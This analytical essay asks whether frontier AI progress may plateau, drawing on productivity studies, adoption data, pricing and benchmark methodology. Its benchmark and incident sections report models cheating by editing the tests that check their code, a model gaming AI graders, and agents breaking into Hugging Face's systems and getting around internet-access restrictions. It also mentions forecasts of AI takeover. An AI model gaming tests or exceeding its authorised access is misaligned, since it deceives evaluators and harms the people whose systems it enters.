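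These figures probably overstate the problem for office summaries, because a chatbot writing minutes already has the transcript, whereas one answering a question about the news has to find reliable and recent reports. But models also distort text they are given. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. A typical mistake would be to turn "the drug helped patients in this trial" into "the drug helps patients". The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to contain such broad generalisations, and asking the models to be accurate made the problem worse.

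Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates may not apply to current ones. The time spent checking would still matter if progress stopped now. Suppose a report takes 40 minutes to read, while its summary takes 2 minutes to read and 15 to check against the original. If one summary in 20 contains an error that gets past the check and takes five hours to fix, that adds an average of 15 minutes per summary. The summary then saves only 8 of the 40 minutes, as the first row of the table shows.

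| | Reading and checking | Average cost of errors | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 17 minutes | 15 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Better model: one serious error in 100 summaries | 17 minutes | 3 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Same model, with links from each claim to its source | 7 minutes | 15 minutes | 18 minutes |

In this example, a simple change to the software helps almost as much as a much more accurate model. The links let the reader check each claim in seconds, though they don't make errors rarer. How much an office can gain this way depends on what it writes. In the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, about half the people writing emails with Copilot said checking took less time than usual. For presentations, 30% said it took longer. Legal and policy staff found Copilot less useful because their work depends on exact wording and context.

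People who use models for routine writing should usually keep more of the time they save than the scientists in the survey that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, because an email about a meeting room needs less checking than a scientific claim.

### How savings can grow with the same model

A simple formula shows how much time an office could save:

$$G = w \times s \times a$$

Here $G$ is the share of all working hours saved, $w$ is the share of working hours spent on routine writing, $s$ is the share of that time the tool saves, and $a$ is the share of workers who use it. The table compares the 40% saving from Noy and Zhang's experiment with the 17% saving on email from the revised Copilot study, assuming routine writing takes up 20% of everyone's working hours.

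| Workers using the tool | Hours saved if writing takes 40% less time | Hours saved if writing takes 17% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| 40% | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| 80% | 6.4% | 2.7% |
| 100% | 8% | 3.4% |

If adoption rose from 20% to 80% over four years and writing took 40% less time, the share of all office hours saved would grow by 1.2 percentage points a year. Once adoption stopped rising, the saving would stay at 6.4%. Even if every worker used the tool, it couldn't exceed 8%. Adoption therefore brings a one-time rise in productivity, and claim B, that gains in routine writing continue, would be true only until adoption stopped rising.

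A better model could raise the ceiling by increasing $s$, but so could better use of the same model. In the Danish workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, 7% of workers used them daily. Where employers encouraged their use, provided a company chatbot and trained the staff, 28% used them daily, and 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Some of that difference probably arose because employers did more to promote chatbots where they were already useful. But only about one in eight employers took all three steps in late 2024, so many others could have gotten more from the models they had by doing so.

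The Copilot experiment also suggests that how often people use the tool depends heavily on their employer. At one firm, the average licence holder used it in 6% of weeks, and at another in 75%. Where people worked predicted how often they used Copilot better than how much time they had previously spent on email, meetings and documents.

Workers can also learn to use the tools better. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with or without a language model. The model helped on average, but people gained more if they could prompt it well and filter and verify its answers. Their previous grades didn't predict who gained most. Employers can teach these skills without a new model, though the experiment tested studying a technical subject, which is quite different from writing emails.

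Less skilled workers may have the most to gain. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports another randomised experiment, in which AI narrowed the performance gap between more and less educated people. The gap remained in a follow-up exercise without AI, so people would need to keep using the tool to keep the benefit. Noy and Zhang also found that ChatGPT helped weak writers most. If such workers have been slow to adopt these tools, later adopters could save more time than earlier ones did, and gains would keep growing for longer.

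The largest remaining gains may come from reorganising work. Participants in the Copilot experiment spent about five hours a week in Teams meetings. If reliable summaries let a team drop one of those hours, each member would save 2.5% of a 40-hour week, almost as much as the ceiling in the right-hand column of the table. The team would need to trust the summaries and agree to meet less, but it could use the model it already had.

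### How far adoption has gone

*The use of AI is increasing* (Elbrønd, 2026) reports that the share of people in Denmark who had used generative AI for work rose from just under 24% in October 2023 to just over 56% in December 2025. At that rate, it would reach 90% in the spring of 2028. Adoption usually slows as it approaches its limit, so the actual date would probably be later, but gains from new users alone are unlikely to last much beyond the end of the decade in countries like Denmark.

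However, these figures measure how many people use AI, not how much of their writing they do with it. The average licence holder in the Copilot experiment used the tool in only 41% of weeks. Time savings in offices could therefore keep growing after nearly everyone had tried a chatbot, as occasional users became regular ones.

Some evidence suggests that growth in AI writing has already slowed. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), Weixin Liang and colleagues used changes in how often certain words appeared to estimate how much public text involved a language model. Their estimates rose rapidly after ChatGPT's release but had levelled off by late 2024, at about 18% for consumer complaints about financial services and 24% for corporate press releases.

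Liang and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may have become harder to detect, which could explain the levelling. Their method also misses people who use AI to summarise a report and then write the reply by hand. The levelling still suggests that AI use for a particular kind of text can stop growing well before it reaches 100%, even while models are improving. It doesn't show that people had finished adopting AI, since the Danish figures kept rising through 2025.

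Ramp's payment data show a similar slowdown in new adoption among businesses. Existing customers have kept spending more, but mostly on programming, so the increase is poor evidence about email.

### Price per token and price per task

A frozen model can still get cheaper, and people disagree about how fast prices are falling because they measure different things. Providers usually charge by the token, while a customer cares about the cost of a finished task:

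$$\text{cost per task} = \text{price per token} \times \text{tokens per task}$$

If the price per token falls to a tenth but a new reasoning model uses 20 times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price per token of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues instead measured the cost of running whole benchmarks, and found that the cost of a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. Customers can still end up paying more if they switch to models that reason for longer or give the models more work.

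In a plateau, this dispute would matter less for routine writing. A short email would need about as many tokens next year as today, so a lower price per token would mean a lower price per email. But that price is already tiny compared with the cost of labour, so even a tenfold cut would save almost nothing. At $10 per million tokens, generating a 400-word email costs about half a cent, while ten minutes of a worker's time at $30 an hour costs $5.

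Subscriptions cost more but are also usually cheap compared with wages. Microsoft launched Copilot for businesses at $30 per user per month. The average saving of 1.3 hours a week is about 5.6 hours a month, so the licence pays for itself if an hour of the worker's time is worth more than about $5.40. This assumes that workers use the saved time for something valuable, which neither the Copilot experiment nor the British trials could establish.

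Lower prices would matter more for text that is generated without anyone requesting each piece. A company might hesitate to pay for a summary of every email thread and meeting, since its staff would read only a few. If the summaries became almost free, it could produce them all and let people search them later. Cheap models could also reach small firms and people who now use only free versions.

### Whether AI will spread like electricity

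The case for long-lasting gains draws heavily on *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. They think the later stages take much longer because organisations have to change how they work, and they expect AI's economic effects to unfold over decades.

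The main historical comparison is with electricity. Early factory owners often replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. An office that uses AI to write the same weekly report faster is like a factory that only replaced its engine. It might gain more by giving managers direct access to the information and dropping the report.

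If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about adoption, a stall in 2027 would leave companies with many years of useful work to do with existing models, though the two don't argue that models will stop improving. In *An AI Plateau?* (EDUCAUSE Review, 2025), the college technology executive Brian Basgen takes a similar view of higher education. He argues that language models could remain useful for summarising information and suggesting ideas even if they fall short on reasoning and judgement. His doubts about reasoning look dated after the results of 2026, but his argument about usefulness doesn't depend on those doubts.

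In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project argue that AI is already spreading much faster than earlier technologies, partly because people start using it without waiting for their employers. They also expect future systems to be capable enough to get around many of the usual delays in adoption. A plateau would remove this second reason for fast adoption, but people could still start using existing models without waiting for their employers.

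The Danish evidence partly supports both sides. Even in workplaces that took no steps to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one at work by late 2024. But individual adoption hadn't visibly changed pay or employment. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that some organisations may be at the bottom of a J-curve, an early period in which a company pays for training and reorganisation before it sees the benefits.

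The J-curve is plausible, but it can be used to explain away any disappointing result. If it is correct, employers who started early should see gains first. As of December 2024, Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots showed no difference in employment or total wages, though output might have been a better test. If AI spreads unusually fast, as the critics argue, offices will use up the gains from existing models sooner, and routine writing will stop improving earlier after a stall.

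### What a funding collapse would do to users

A long stall could drive investors away, and some users might then pay more. AI companies have kept some services cheap or free to attract customers, but they can't do that indefinitely without outside money. A collapse could also leave fewer competitors and make the survivors freer to raise prices. The damage might spread well beyond AI. Constantin reports that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, accounted for more than 15% of the gains in the American stock market in 2025.

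Other effects would push prices down. Developers would no longer have to recover the cost of training ever larger models, and they could use the chips from those training runs to serve customers. Large developers already use 60–80% of their compute to answer users, so moving the rest over would increase their capacity to serve users by 25–67%. Bankrupt companies' data centres would probably keep running under new owners who had bought them cheaply. Similarly, many of the companies that had laid fibre-optic cable failed after the telecoms crash of the early 2000s, but the cable remained, and internet traffic became very cheap to carry.

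Chips don't last as long as cable, so the glut would be shorter. Even after it ended, companies could run models that anyone can download, which would limit how much a surviving provider could charge for ordinary drafting. Prices would also have to rise a great deal before routine use stopped being worth the money. If Copilot's launch price tripled to $90 a month, the average licence would still pay for itself for any worker whose time was worth more than about $16 an hour, provided the saved time was useful. People who rely on free versions would be more exposed to price rises.

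A collapse would probably do more harm by slowing integration. Start-ups that connect models to company records might fail, and in a recession employers might cancel training and new software. But large AI companies would need income from the models they had, so they might put more effort into office tools, as they do in CFG's plateau scenario. Most likely, savings would grow more slowly for a few years and offices would keep most of their existing gains.

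### When more text is worth less

If a tool makes writing faster, people may write more instead of spending less time on it. Some of the extra text is useful. A small shop can describe all its products instead of only the most popular ones, and a manager can send notes to people who missed a meeting. But every extra document takes up readers' time. Suppose someone saves ten minutes by letting a model write a longer update, and eight colleagues each spend two extra minutes reading it. The company has lost six minutes, even though the writer would truthfully report a saving. In the British trials, the people using the tool reported the time savings, so the figures couldn't include the extra time readers spent.

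Text can also lose value because it has become easy to produce. Noy and Zhang point out that a written message used to show that a company had put some human labour and thought into it. Customers may care less about such messages once they know a model can write them in seconds.

Language models save job applicants time on writing, but employers end up choosing worse workers. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied applications on Freelancer.com, where clients hire freelancers. Before language models, employers were willing to pay more for workers who had tailored their application to the job, because the effort was a sign of quality, but afterwards they no longer were. Galdin and Silbert estimate that if written applications stopped carrying this information altogether, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth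 14% more often.

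## What evidence would tell a plateau from continued progress

Offices would probably keep saving more time on routine writing for several years even if frontier models stopped improving, so those savings can't show whether the models have reached a plateau. The evidence has to come from the models themselves, and it takes time to become clear because progress that is about to level off looks almost the same as progress that will continue. Changes in how people test models, or in when companies release them, can also make progress appear to stall or hide a real stall.

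### Why the start of a plateau is hard to see

A logistic curve grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling, $K$. If exponential growth would have brought the time horizon to $h$ by a certain date, the matching logistic curve gives

$$L = \frac{h}{1 + h/K}$$

When the exponential's value $h$ is a tenth of the ceiling $K$, the logistic curve is only 9% lower than the exponential. When $h$ equals $K$, the logistic curve is half as high. If the ceiling is 100 hours and the exponential starts at 10 hours and doubles every four months, the gap grows from 9% to 50% in about 13 months.

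| Month | Exponential | Logistic | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 hours | 9 hours | 9% |
| 4 | 20 hours | 17 hours | 17% |
| 8 | 40 hours | 29 hours | 29% |
| 12 | 80 hours | 44 hours | 44% |
| 16 | 160 hours | 62 hours | 62% |
| 24 | 640 hours | 86 hours | 86% |

In the first year, the logistic horizon still grows almost fivefold, which most people would call rapid progress.

METR's measurements of single models are too imprecise to detect the early differences. Its interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12, so the true value could have been 58% lower. In the example, the logistic curve doesn't fall that far below the exponential until about month 15, when the horizon is already more than half of the ceiling. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of 14½ hours to 8 or 20. According to ErnestScribbler,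 the intervals should also be about 14% wider than METR reports, because METR treats the human completion times as exact.

The doubling time is a better signal than any one horizon. In the example, it lengthens from 4.4 months at the start to 8 months when $h$ reaches $K$, just after the first year. ErnestScribbler's corrections changed METR's doubling times by less than 10%, so the much larger change in the example should stand out. But METR needs results from several new models to estimate a doubling time, which adds months to the wait.

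METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve to its chart. It has seen no sign of a slowdown, and because the left side of a logistic curve looks exponential, tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The second reason is better, because a logistic curve with a distant ceiling fits steady exponential growth just as well as an exponential does, so the lack of a slowdown so far can't rule out a later plateau.

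### A plateau forecast for mid-2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on June 6, 2025. The logistic curve's average squared error was about a twelfth that of METR's exponential curve.

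Much of that advantage could come from how they measured error. METR fits its curve to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted theirs to the horizon itself, so the same error counts as 27 minutes for GPT-5, whose horizon was originally estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes, but as less than a minute for GPT-4. The last few models therefore largely determine the curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

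Evidence against the curve appeared almost immediately. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. If this one passes close to GPT-5's time horizon in August 2025, two months after the inflection, its ceiling must be below about four and a half hours. METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes in December, which is above that ceiling, though the estimate had a wide margin of error.

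Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model, which separates a language model's basic ability from what it gains by learning to reason:

$$h = \gamma_1 \, b \, (1 + \gamma_2 \, r)$$

Here $b$ is basic ability, $r$ is reasoning ability (zero for models without reasoning training), and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set the scale of each. Each ability follows its own logistic curve over time. Because the two are multiplied together, rapid gains in reasoning can keep the total growing after basic ability has started to level off. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, and then levelled off.

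They also proved that a product of several logistic curves grows exponentially, then more and more slowly, and finally stops. Suppose three sources of improvement each double the time horizon every year, so that together they multiply it by eight. As the sources level off one by one, growth falls to fourfold a year, then to twofold, and then stops, unless researchers find a new source. METR's data have so far shown faster growth since 2024 instead, as one would expect just after a new source appears.

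Later models allow a rough check of the forecast. If horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's level, they would have reached about 7 hours by July 2026 on METR's original tasks, or about 10 hours on the larger set METR used from January. Under the forecast, reasoning ability would be halfway to its ceiling by then, so the horizon could only about double afterwards, to around 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and GPT-6 Astra reached about a working week in September.

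The exponential forecast with a seven-month doubling time was also too low. In April, Lee extrapolated a doubling time of six or seven months and expected models to manage week-long tasks in 2027.

METR changed its tasks again in November, so Astra's horizon isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. The ECI provides a second check. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee gives Astra a score of 166, 16 points above GPT-5's score 13 months earlier. That pace is slightly faster than the usual 14 points a year.

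The forecast has therefore failed so far, though only five months have passed since the two curves were supposed to separate. Ge and colleagues said they weren't offering a rigorous forecast and that exponential growth was also plausible. Their more general argument is still good. If progress comes from a series of methods that each run out, a smooth past trend doesn't guarantee that researchers will find the next method in time.

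### When a test has become too easy

Saturation is probably the most common false sign of a stall. MMLU scores have been nearly flat since 2024, while models have improved enormously on harder tests. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) found the same pattern in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. As of March 2026, the top five coding models were within 1.3 percentage points of one another on that benchmark but 9.1 points apart on the science test GPQA Diamond. Most of these scores come from the companies themselves. Someone following only the programming test could have concluded that the leading models had converged. Amin cites research that found saturation in half of all active benchmarks.

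METR's tests have had the same problem. In its February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) described a task set it had introduced only weeks earlier as nearly saturated. Harder tasks take time and money to make. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take a month off to do it. If models keep improving, they will probably saturate METR's tasks again.

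In a real stall, unlike saturation, scores would stay flat in the middle of the range, where there is still room to improve. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, has that room. When it came out in early 2025, the best model scored 13.4%. By April 2026 the record was 44.7%. If the record had stayed near 13% over that period, that would have been decent evidence of a stall, at least in the kind of knowledge the exam tests.

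### Harnesses and scoring rules

A change of harness can look like progress in the model. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract games. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. Comparing an old model's score on the standard harness with a new model's score on the other could therefore show a gain of about 37 points even if the two models were equally good.

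The harness can also change which model is ahead. Claude Fable 5.2 later beat Astra easily with the minimal harness, but Astra was slightly ahead when each model had a harness adapted to it. Only scores from the same harness can show whether models are improving.

Scoring rules matter too, especially when models cheat. For example, a model might edit the test that checks its program so that the program passes without working. METR has people review suspicious attempts and re-score them. Suppose a model makes 60 attempts at 16-hour tasks, of which 24 succeed without cheating, 24 fail and 12 pass only by cheating. The horizons in the table assume that the model's 50% horizon is eight times its 80% horizon.

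| How the tester counts the 12 cheats | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 40% | 9 hours |
| Not at all | 50% | 16 hours |
| As successes | 60% | 29 hours |

The highest horizon is more than three times the lowest, a difference of about six months of progress at the pace reported in November. METR had this kind of problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, when different scoring rules gave three different horizons, and it did not consider the figures robust.

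Cheating can also distort the trend if it becomes more common. Counting cheats as failures could make improving models look stalled, while counting them as successes could hide a stall. The problem will probably persist, since thezvi thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, even when that isn't what the user wanted.

Comparing two models' scores can be misleading if the scores count success differently. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra correctly answered 62.5% of the questions on a test of financial and business analysis in all five of its attempts. Its average score on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5% to 91%. It would be 62.5% if Astra got all the other questions wrong every time, and 91% if every question were equally hard, because a model that is right 91% of the time has about a 62.5% chance of being right five times in a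 row. Comparing the 62.5% figure with another model's single-attempt score could therefore make Astra look worse than it is.

Companies also don't always compare models on the same tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks that triggered a fallback model. If Fable averaged 50% on the 113 tasks, including the other nine could have raised or lowered its score by up to 3.7 points.

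Even careful changes to a benchmark make old and new results harder to compare. When METR (2026) introduced its larger task set in January, it re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured. Most of the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals were wide enough to allow large changes.

### Models that the public can't see

Public charts can also flatten because companies don't release their best models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that the recent acceleration is visible only if you include companies' unreleased models, as METR did at Anthropic. Wildeford adds that companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do. The figure is loose, but it is a reason to expect the same model to achieve more inside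 the company than outside.

A longer wait before release looks like a stall at first. Suppose a company that releases its models as soon as they are ready starts holding each one back for six months. The public sees no progress for half a year, even though the company has not slowed down. After that, models arrive at the old pace, each six months after it was ready.

Gaps in testing have a similar effect. METR publishes a horizon only after a model is public, and an evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks. It never promised to cover every important model, and at one point its list of recent models without a horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. A few months without new results on METR's chart may just mean that its staff had not had time to test new models.

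In 2026, OpenAI also slowed down on purpose. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

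These decisions delayed stronger models only briefly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may have done much of the training for the new models before September, so the launch doesn't prove that every paused training run has restarted. It does show that OpenAI had not run out of ways to improve its models when no release came in October.

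Besides the pauses, the July incident also affected what researchers worked on. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI reports that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment (making models behave as intended) rose by 77% from January to September, and grew faster after the incident. Some of the increase came from new staff and some from researchers who switched from other work. If companies move many more people to this work, capability gains could slow without any technical limit.

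Comparing companies can help show whether a slowdown comes from restraint or a technical limit. While OpenAI was holding models back in September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, so the whole field didn't stop. This comparison wouldn't work if all the leading companies paused together, as some researchers now want. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, is calling for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. During a general pause, outsiders would need scores from unreleased models or would have to wait to see whether progress resumed.

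### What to look for in 2027 and 2028

The table shows what each view implies for the next 12 to 24 months, assuming nobody deliberately stops development. The last column marks the observations that both sides predict.

| What to observe | If frontier models stall | If they keep improving | Does it separate the two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New benchmarks that start with very low scores | Still mostly unsolved after a year | Best scores pass 50% on many within a year | Yes, if there are several |
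| 80% time horizon on real work | Stays near today's 12 minutes or so | About 40 to 95 minutes after a year, if it follows METR's trends | A large rise would rule out a stall; no rise would prove little |
| Judgement tasks | Scores stay flat over several generations of models | Scores rise, perhaps a year or more behind mathematics | Yes, for judgement |
| Returns to added compute | Much larger training runs bring small gains, even with new methods | The ECI keeps rising by roughly 14 points a year | Yes, but companies hold most of the data |
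| Gap between leading and cheap models | Nearly closes and stays closed | Reopens whenever a stronger leading model appears | Yes, on tests that aren't saturated |
| Price of a given level of ability | Keeps falling | Keeps falling | **No, both predict it** |
| AI companies' revenue | Keeps growing for some time | Keeps growing | **No, both predict it at first** |
| Use of AI for routine writing | Keeps rising | Keeps rising | **No, both predict it** |

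New benchmarks are the easiest of these for outsiders to check, but one hard benchmark isn't enough to show a plateau. It might contain broken questions or test something developers have ignored. Several different benchmarks that stay unsolved for a year would be much more convincing, particularly if they were published before the models were trained. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 passed 80% within eight months, which is the opposite of what you would expect in a plateau.

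The figures for the 80% horizon start from Naam's estimate of 12 minutes for research tasks at OpenAI. The lower figure assumes that the horizon doubles every seven months, and the upper figure assumes every four. Growth in the 80% horizon would be more informative than a lack of growth, because the horizon has hardly moved in recent months even though models were improving. Another flat year would be stronger evidence for Naam's doubts about benchmarks than for a plateau.

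Some of the most useful tests of judgement are ones that models still fail. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. If Epoch AI repeats the test over the next two years with the same standard, the results will be a good guide to whether progress is reaching ordinary professional work. Reports and analyses are also closer to office writing than most benchmark tasks are.

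OpenAI has a similar test, GDPval v2, which uses longer projects from consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra while producing 22% less text. The gain took about eleven weeks, so it counts against a plateau in this kind of work. But the test is internal to OpenAI, and outsiders can't check whether the company trained its models on similar projects.

An overall index could miss a stall that affects only judgement. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no such change on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no outside tools, but the data covered only about a year before reasoning models. Epoch AI now publishes separate scores for some fields. Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. Similar scores for judgement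 tasks would be very helpful, but people would have to grade the work.

The earliest sign of a plateau would probably be falling returns to compute, because developers would notice that extra spending was buying less before the public noticed anything. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used about $23,000 worth. If that spending keeps growing while OpenAI's internal capability index rises at the same pace, each point of progress will cost far more. Any such comparison would have to allow for a delay, because the experiments that agents run this month can only improve later models.

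Outsiders see very little of this evidence. Naam wants Anthropic to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's, and OpenAI argues that AI developers should have to report how much AI is speeding up their research. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic is giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. They may be among the first independent researchers to see a slowdown, but they need Anthropic's permission to report it in detail.

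The gap between leading and cheap models depends on how fast the leading models improve. If cheap models reach any given level six months after the leaders, and the leaders gain 14 ECI points a year, the gap will be about 7 points. If the leaders stop improving, the cheap models will catch up within six months. GPT-6.2 Sol already scores within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on one difficult programming benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost. That might be an early sign of a stall, or OpenAI may have become better at making cheap models. The next leading model should help show which explanation is right, because continued progress would widen the gap again.

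Revenue usually gets too much attention in this debate. Companies have so much left to do with existing models that AI revenue could grow for years after a stall. Falling revenue wouldn't be clear evidence of a stall either, since a recession or a price war could cause it while models kept improving.

Failed predictions of extremely fast progress would also be weak evidence of a plateau. According to thezvi, Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. The researcher Benjamin Todd, extrapolating from Anthropic's internal data, projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that this research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. If neither has happened by 2028, these forecasts will have been wrong, but models could still have improved as much in 2027 as they did in 2026.

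### How much one observation should count

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far an observation should change someone's mind. If $E$ is the observation, then

$$P(\text{stall} \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid \text{stall})\,P(\text{stall})}{P(E \mid \text{stall})\,P(\text{stall}) + P(E \mid \text{progress})\,P(\text{progress})}$$

The following numbers are invented. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a stall has begun. A year later, three hard new benchmarks are all still mostly unsolved. The person thinks this had a 40% chance of happening in a stall and a 5% chance if models were still improving, so it is eight times as likely in a stall:

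$$\frac{0.40 \times 0.20}{0.40 \times 0.20 + 0.05 \times 0.80} = \frac{0.08}{0.12} \approx 67\%$$

Now suppose the person learns instead that more offices are using AI to write emails. If this had a 95% chance of happening either way, the calculation gives

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.20}{0.95 \times 0.20 + 0.95 \times 0.80} = 20\%$$

Reports of rising adoption, however many there are, don't change the probability of a plateau if they are equally likely whether capabilities have stalled or are still improving.

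False signals matter because they make it more likely that benchmarks will stay unsolved even without a technical limit. Suppose there is no such limit, but there is a one-in-five chance that companies hold back their best models, in which case the benchmarks are as likely to stay unsolved as they would be in a stall. The probability that they stay unsolved without a limit then rises from 5% to 12%, and seeing them unsolved raises the probability of a stall to only about 45%. Ruling out a deliberate pause can therefore be as informative as another benchmark result.

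A second observation also counts fully only if it is independent of the first. An independent one that was eight times as likely in a stall as under continued progress would raise the 67% to 94%. A flat ECI would add much less if the ECI included the same three benchmarks. Results from real work, or from a company's own training runs, would add more.

People who start with different views can reasonably keep disagreeing for a while. Someone who initially put the chance of a stall at 5% would raise it to only 30% after the first observation, and would still think continued progress more likely. A second, independent observation of the same strength would raise the estimate to 77%.
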